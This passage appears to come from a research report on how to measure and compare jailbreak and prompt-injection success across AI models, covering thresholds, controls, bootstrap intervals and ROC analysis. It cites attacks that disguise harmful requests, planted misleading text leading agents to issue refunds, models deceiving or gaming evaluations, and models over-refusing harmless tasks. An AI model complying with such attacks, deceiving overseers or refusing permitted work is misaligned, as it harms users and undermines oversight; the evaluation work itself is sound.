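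These signals measure perceived harm and the refusal threshold only indirectly. For instance, the rewritten requests activated the refusal signal, yet the model still complied. The harmfulness signal may also depend heavily on wording. When Mishra and colleagues trained Latent Guard and a simple word-based classifier on the same examples, the classifier was better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.75 against Latent Guard's 0.65. The harmfulness signal could therefore fall under attack mainly because the attacker replaced the alarming words.

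Asking the model to rate harm takes less work and doesn't require access to its internals. When Gondil had models predict whether they would refuse requests, the models also rated the harm of each request from 1 to 5. In most errors on "likely harmful" requests, the model predicted that it would refuse but then didn't. Gondil interprets this to mean that models recognise these requests as harmful but refuse less readily than they predict. Collecting the same ratings for attacked requests would show whether the ratings fall along with the refusals. However, an attack that changes the model's answer might also change its rating without changing what the model otherwise treats as harmful.

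### Whether the cause matters to the person harmed

The attack success rate is worth reporting even when d′ and c are available, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever parameter changed. If two models give the same dangerous help equally often under attack, they are equally dangerous in that respect, and anyone choosing between them should start with that rate.

The right fix depends on how the attack works. In the table, disguising harmful requests and making the model less willing to refuse each raise compliance to 50%. Lowering the model's refusal threshold by 1 everywhere would bring compliance back to 16% in both cases, but the model would then refuse half of all plain harmless requests. If the attack makes the model less willing to refuse, the developer could instead train it to keep its usual threshold inside the jailbreak wrapper. This would bring compliance down to 16%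 and keep false refusals of plain requests at 16%. That training wouldn't help against a disguise, which doesn't change the threshold. The developer would have to train the model to recognise disguised requests as harmful, or use a separate detector that can.

Liu and colleagues added a strict clause to the system prompt that told agents to check each request and to refuse or ask a question if any check failed. With the clause, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 93% of the tasks that called for abstention, up from 79%, but it also abstained from 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of task, rose only from 1.73 to 1.77.

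The same clause helped DeepSeek V4 Pro much more. Its pass rate on tasks that called for abstention rose from 43% to 67%, while its false abstentions rose only from 8% to 10%, and its d′ increased from 1.32 to 1.80. Instructions can therefore improve discrimination in some models. But the researchers wrote the clause with the benchmark's problem categories in mind, so it might help less with problems it doesn't describe. A milder, more general sentence left DeepSeek's d′ almost unchanged at 1.35 and nearly doubled its false abstentions.

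To address the gap between recognising harm and refusing, Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, both while the model reads the request and while it writes the reply. The training on the reply is meant for attacks that hide the harm until the model starts to answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the improvement.

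## How should a comparison across models be run and reported?

An evaluator should first write down the estimand, which determines whether the headline result uses a shared threshold (to measure absolute harm) or per-model thresholds (to measure departure from each model's benign range). Reporting both takes little extra work, since the evaluator can score the same stored runs twice. But an evaluator who chooses the estimand after seeing both results can choose whichever one favors a preferred model.

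### Tasks, tries and controls

Every target model should face the same tasks, with the same number of tries per task and the same rule for combining the results. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) shows how much the number of tries matters. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested five language models as agents on 90 workplace tasks, planting misleading text in material the agent had to read. Some attacks gave a direct instruction, such as issuing a larger refund. Others supplied a false fact, rule or warning that would lead to the same refund. With no defence in place, at least one direct instruction worked on 25% of tasks, and at least one of the other attacks on 54%. But each task had at most three direct instructions and up to 15 of the others. With three attacks of each kind per task, the figures were 25% and 33%.

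The unattacked control needs the same number of tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study with about 50 tries per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, but the jailbreak may have added little beyond the effect of repetition.

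For every model, the evaluator should collect benign runs, attacked runs and attacked-benign runs, in which the same attack surrounds a harmless request. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapper. On Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output from 5% to 27%. They also computed a harm score between 0 and 1 from the model's internal activity before it replied. Their published effects imply that wrapping lowered this score by 0.22 on harmful requests and raised it by 0.03 on harmless ones, so the wrapper didn't lower every score. Redirection attacks also need a control run in which the robot receives the attacker's task directly, as in the experiments of Puthumanaillam and colleagues.

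### Scores, splits and labels

The evaluator should store the output, raw score and verdict for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies lacked the detail needed to recompute success rates. The log should also include the detector's exact input. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same saved outputs, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten prompt. The share classified as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

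Next, the evaluator should randomly divide the benign tasks into a calibration set for choosing the thresholds and a test set for measuring how often those thresholds flag new benign runs. The false-positive rate on the calibration set would be roughly 5% by construction. All runs of a task should go in the same set, because otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of the calibration runs. Luo and colleagues took this precaution by splitting their source prompts before paraphrasing or translating them.

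Very strict thresholds need very large calibration sets. *FARE* (2026), a study of image generators, calculates that even with 10,000 calibration images, a target false-positive rate of 0.1% can give a true rate from 0.05% to 0.17%.

People should then label a random sample of each model's outputs, including outputs the detector did not flag, without knowing which model produced them. A detector that separates harmful from harmless requests still needs checking against outcomes, as Luo and colleagues' results show. Automated judges rated 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests as successful, and these tended to have lower harm scores than the 73 that failed. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the detector flagged 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. If the labels show that the detector's error rates differ between target models, each model needs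 its own correction, for example with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

### What to report

The evaluator can apply the shared threshold and the per-model thresholds to the same runs. The report should give the value of every threshold, the benign data used to set it and its false-positive rate on new benign runs. It should also give the attack success rate for each model under both kinds of threshold, and how often the model causes harm when nobody attacks it. *EnvTrap*, for example, reports the share of safe scenes that each robot completes without a hazard separately from the attack success rate.

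A comparison should report the measured false-positive rate as well as the target, because the two can differ widely. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) so that each detector flagged 1% of 399 ordinary prompts. At these thresholds, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of ordinary emails and tables, and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. The smallest detector flagged 3% and 13%, respectively.

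Two graphs show how the results depend on the choice of threshold. The first plots each model's attack success rate against a threshold shared by all models. The second plots the success rate against the target false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each model at every point, which gives each model's ROC curve for attacked versus benign runs.

### A bootstrap that resets the thresholds

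A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times and recalculating the result. For this comparison, it has to redraw the benign runs as well as the attacked ones:

1. Draw calibration tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Use the same draw for every model, and include all of each model's benign runs on those tasks.
2. Reset each model's threshold with the original rule, such as the 95th percentile of its redrawn benign scores.
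3. Draw test tasks in the same way, again with one draw for all models, and take their attacked and benign runs.
4. Calculate the success rates, the false-positive rates and the differences between models. A shared threshold that came from an outside standard stays fixed, but one computed from pooled benign runs needs resetting too.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

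Biswas redrew only the attacks, so his intervals leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 calibration runs and 1,000 attacked runs on independent tasks, and A's success rate is 20 points higher than B's with per-model thresholds at 5%. Holding the thresholds fixed gives an interval of about 15 to 24 points for this difference, and resetting them widens it to about 11 to 28.

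This has a precedent in medical statistics. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) describes a method that re-estimates a fitted parameter in every redraw, and its simulations showed that holding the parameter fixed could produce intervals that contained the true value much less often than they should. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a software package that rebuilds two ROC curves in each redraw and compares their hit rates at the same false-positive rate, which in effect resets both thresholds. They advise 10,000 redraws, because 2,000 give only one reliable digit. The package doesn't keep calibration and test data apart, so an evaluator would have to add that step.

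Drawing whole tasks accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tested the same approach on repeated diagnostic tests of pigs. Drawing whole animals gave intervals that contained the true value at least about 95% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap worked only when differences between animals were negligible.

Testing every model on the same sample of tasks removes the noise from tasks that are hard or easy for all of them. With 200 shared tasks and fixed thresholds, the difference between success rates of 64% and 44% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if the models' results were uncorrelated, and about 7 if their correlation were 0.5.

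McNemar's test also uses shared tasks, but only those on which two models' results differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it to compare ten safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The test suits a shared threshold from an outside standard, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in per-model thresholds because it treats each verdict as fixed. Ten models also make 45 pairs, so some differences will look significant by chance unless the evaluator corrects for the number of comparisons.

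The bootstrap has a weakness at strict thresholds. With 200 benign runs and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, and resampling cannot produce a score above the highest one observed. The Beta distribution for the true false-positive rate is a useful check in this case if the runs are independent.

### Why the ROC area can't settle a ranking

The area under the ROC curve seems to offer a way around choosing a threshold. Models B and C from the earlier example show the difficulty:

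| Measure | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the whole ROC curve | 0.856 | 0.866 |
| Success rate at a 5% false-positive rate | 44% | 32% |
| Success rate at a 20% false-positive rate | 74% | 77% |
| Average success rate for false-positive rates from 0 to 10% | 41% | 30% |

Measured by area under the ROC curve, the attack separates attacked runs from benign runs slightly better on C than on B. But at a 5% false-positive rate, it succeeds much more often on B. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 16%, and C's curve is higher only above that rate, where few evaluators would set a threshold. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns doctors about the same problem and advises against relying on the areas alone when two curves cross.

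Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement either because, as with A and B, the model with the higher average attacked score has the smaller average increase over benign runs.

Two tests can also have equal areas but very different hit rates when the threshold has drifted. Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B as a detector, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The area was 0.96 for both direct injections and jailbreaks, but the detector caught 69% of the injections and 92% of the jailbreaks. It flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the injection test and 8.8% in the jailbreak test. The d′ was about 2.8 in both, so the threshold's position explains nearly all of the difference in hit rates.

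The partial area covers only a chosen range of false-positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average success rate there, which is the last row of the table. Software often reports a standardised version instead:

standardised partial area = ½ × [1 + (partial area − chance area) / (largest possible area − chance area)]

For false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, the largest possible area is 0.1 and the chance area is 0.005. On a scale where a useless attack would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1, B's partial area of 0.041 becomes 0.69 and C's 0.030 becomes 0.63.

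Partial area is useful when evaluators agree that the threshold should be strict but disagree on how strict. If everyone has settled on 5%, the success rate at 5% is a more direct measure. The evaluator should fix the range in advance, because the choice of range can change the result. Widening it to 0–50% would put C narrowly ahead of B.

Robin and colleagues showed how much the range matters when they compared two predictors of poor recovery in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. Over the range where false alarms are rare, the predictors had almost the same partial area (3.1% and 3.0%, out of a possible 10%). Over the range where few patients are missed, they had partial areas of 4.3% and 1.4%.

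### What a stable sweep leaves untested

Evaluators often defend a threshold by showing that other thresholds give a similar ranking. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, did this for 11 language models. They tested each model on 1,052 scenarios that could lead it to deceive people, game an evaluation or evade oversight. A judge model compared each answer and its reasoning with a list of warning signs. The score was the weighted share of signs present, and a score above 0.3 counted as risky. The study involved no attacks, so its rates measure risky behaviour rather than attack success.

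They moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. The rankings at any two thresholds had a correlation above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. The published figures for three of the models are:

| Model | Risky at threshold 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

Kumarage and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate throughout, but in these figures glm-4.7's rate is higher at both ends of the threshold range. That change in ranking is minor compared with the change in the size of the differences. The rate for glm-4.7 was about twice glm-5's at a threshold of 0.1 and 18 times as high at 0.5. They say they chose 0.3 partly because it spread the models furthest apart, which also makes the differences look larger than they would at most other thresholds.

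All 11 models shared one threshold at every step of this sweep, so it can't show what would happen if each model had its own. Model B has a higher success rate than model A at every possible shared threshold, but with per-model thresholds, A has the higher success rate at every false-positive rate. Each sweep would therefore give a stable ranking of the two models, but the rankings would be opposite. The robot benchmark by Fan and colleagues also varied only shared limits, so its sensitivity tests don't show what would happen with per-model limits either.

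Sweeping the same thresholds across all models also can't reveal whether a detector scores one model too high, since the error would be present at every threshold. Kumarage and colleagues used a single judge for all the models and list this as a limitation. Human labels on each model's outputs would test for this error.

### A worked report for models A and B

Suppose an outside safety standard puts the harm limit at 1.645, so that the earlier rates for A and B still apply. The evaluator has 1,000 calibration runs, 1,000 new benign runs and 1,000 attacked runs for each model, and people have labelled 200 random outputs of each kind. The labels are invented for the example, and the brackets give 95% intervals:

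| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Unattacked runs above it | 5% (3.8–6.5%) | 26% (23–29%) |
| Unattacked runs that people judged harmful | 9 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Attacked runs above it | 64% (61–67%) | 80% (78–83%) |
| Attacked runs that people judged harmful | 126 of 200 | 158 of 200 |
| Per-model threshold (5% target) | 1.645 | 2.645 |
| New benign runs above it | 5% (3.8–6.5%) | 5% (3.8–6.5%) |
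| Attacked runs above it | 64% (58–70%) | 44% (38–50%) |

These results would support the following conclusion:

> Under this attack, B exceeded the safety limit more often than A (80% against 64%), and human labels are consistent with this. B also exceeded it more often without an attack (26% against 5%). The attack had a larger effect on A relative to each model's ordinary behaviour, pushing 64% of A's runs past A's own threshold and 44% of B's runs past B's. These findings apply to the tasks, attack and number of tries tested here.

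### Signs of trouble

Several patterns in a table like this call for another look before anyone publishes a ranking:

- The ranking reverses between the shared and per-model thresholds. The models' benign scores probably differ, and human labels can help to show why.
- A model has a low success rate at its own threshold and a high unattacked harm rate. This is how the clumsy robot came to look robust.
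- False-positive rates on new benign runs differ between models by more than chance would explain. The evaluator should recalibrate on benign data closer to the test tasks.
- The detector flags attacked-benign runs about as often as attacked runs with a harmful goal. It may be reacting to the wording of the attack.
- Unattacked runs already count as successful attacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) counts an attack on the robot policy π₀-FAST as successful whenever the robot fails its task. With no attack at all, this "success rate" averaged 14.5% and reached 31% on one group of tasks.
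- Models readily answer the plain versions of supposedly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that models had answered 31–52% of the time without a jailbreak. Some asked for things like dating-app tips, and of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test.
- A success rate is exactly 0%. The runs could be harmless or could all fall just short of the threshold, and only the raw scores can tell. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the actions of AI agents by severity, three of four models had a rate of 0%, and every one of their runs was at the lowest severity level. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, had a rate of 48%, although 70% of its runs reached level 3 or higher.
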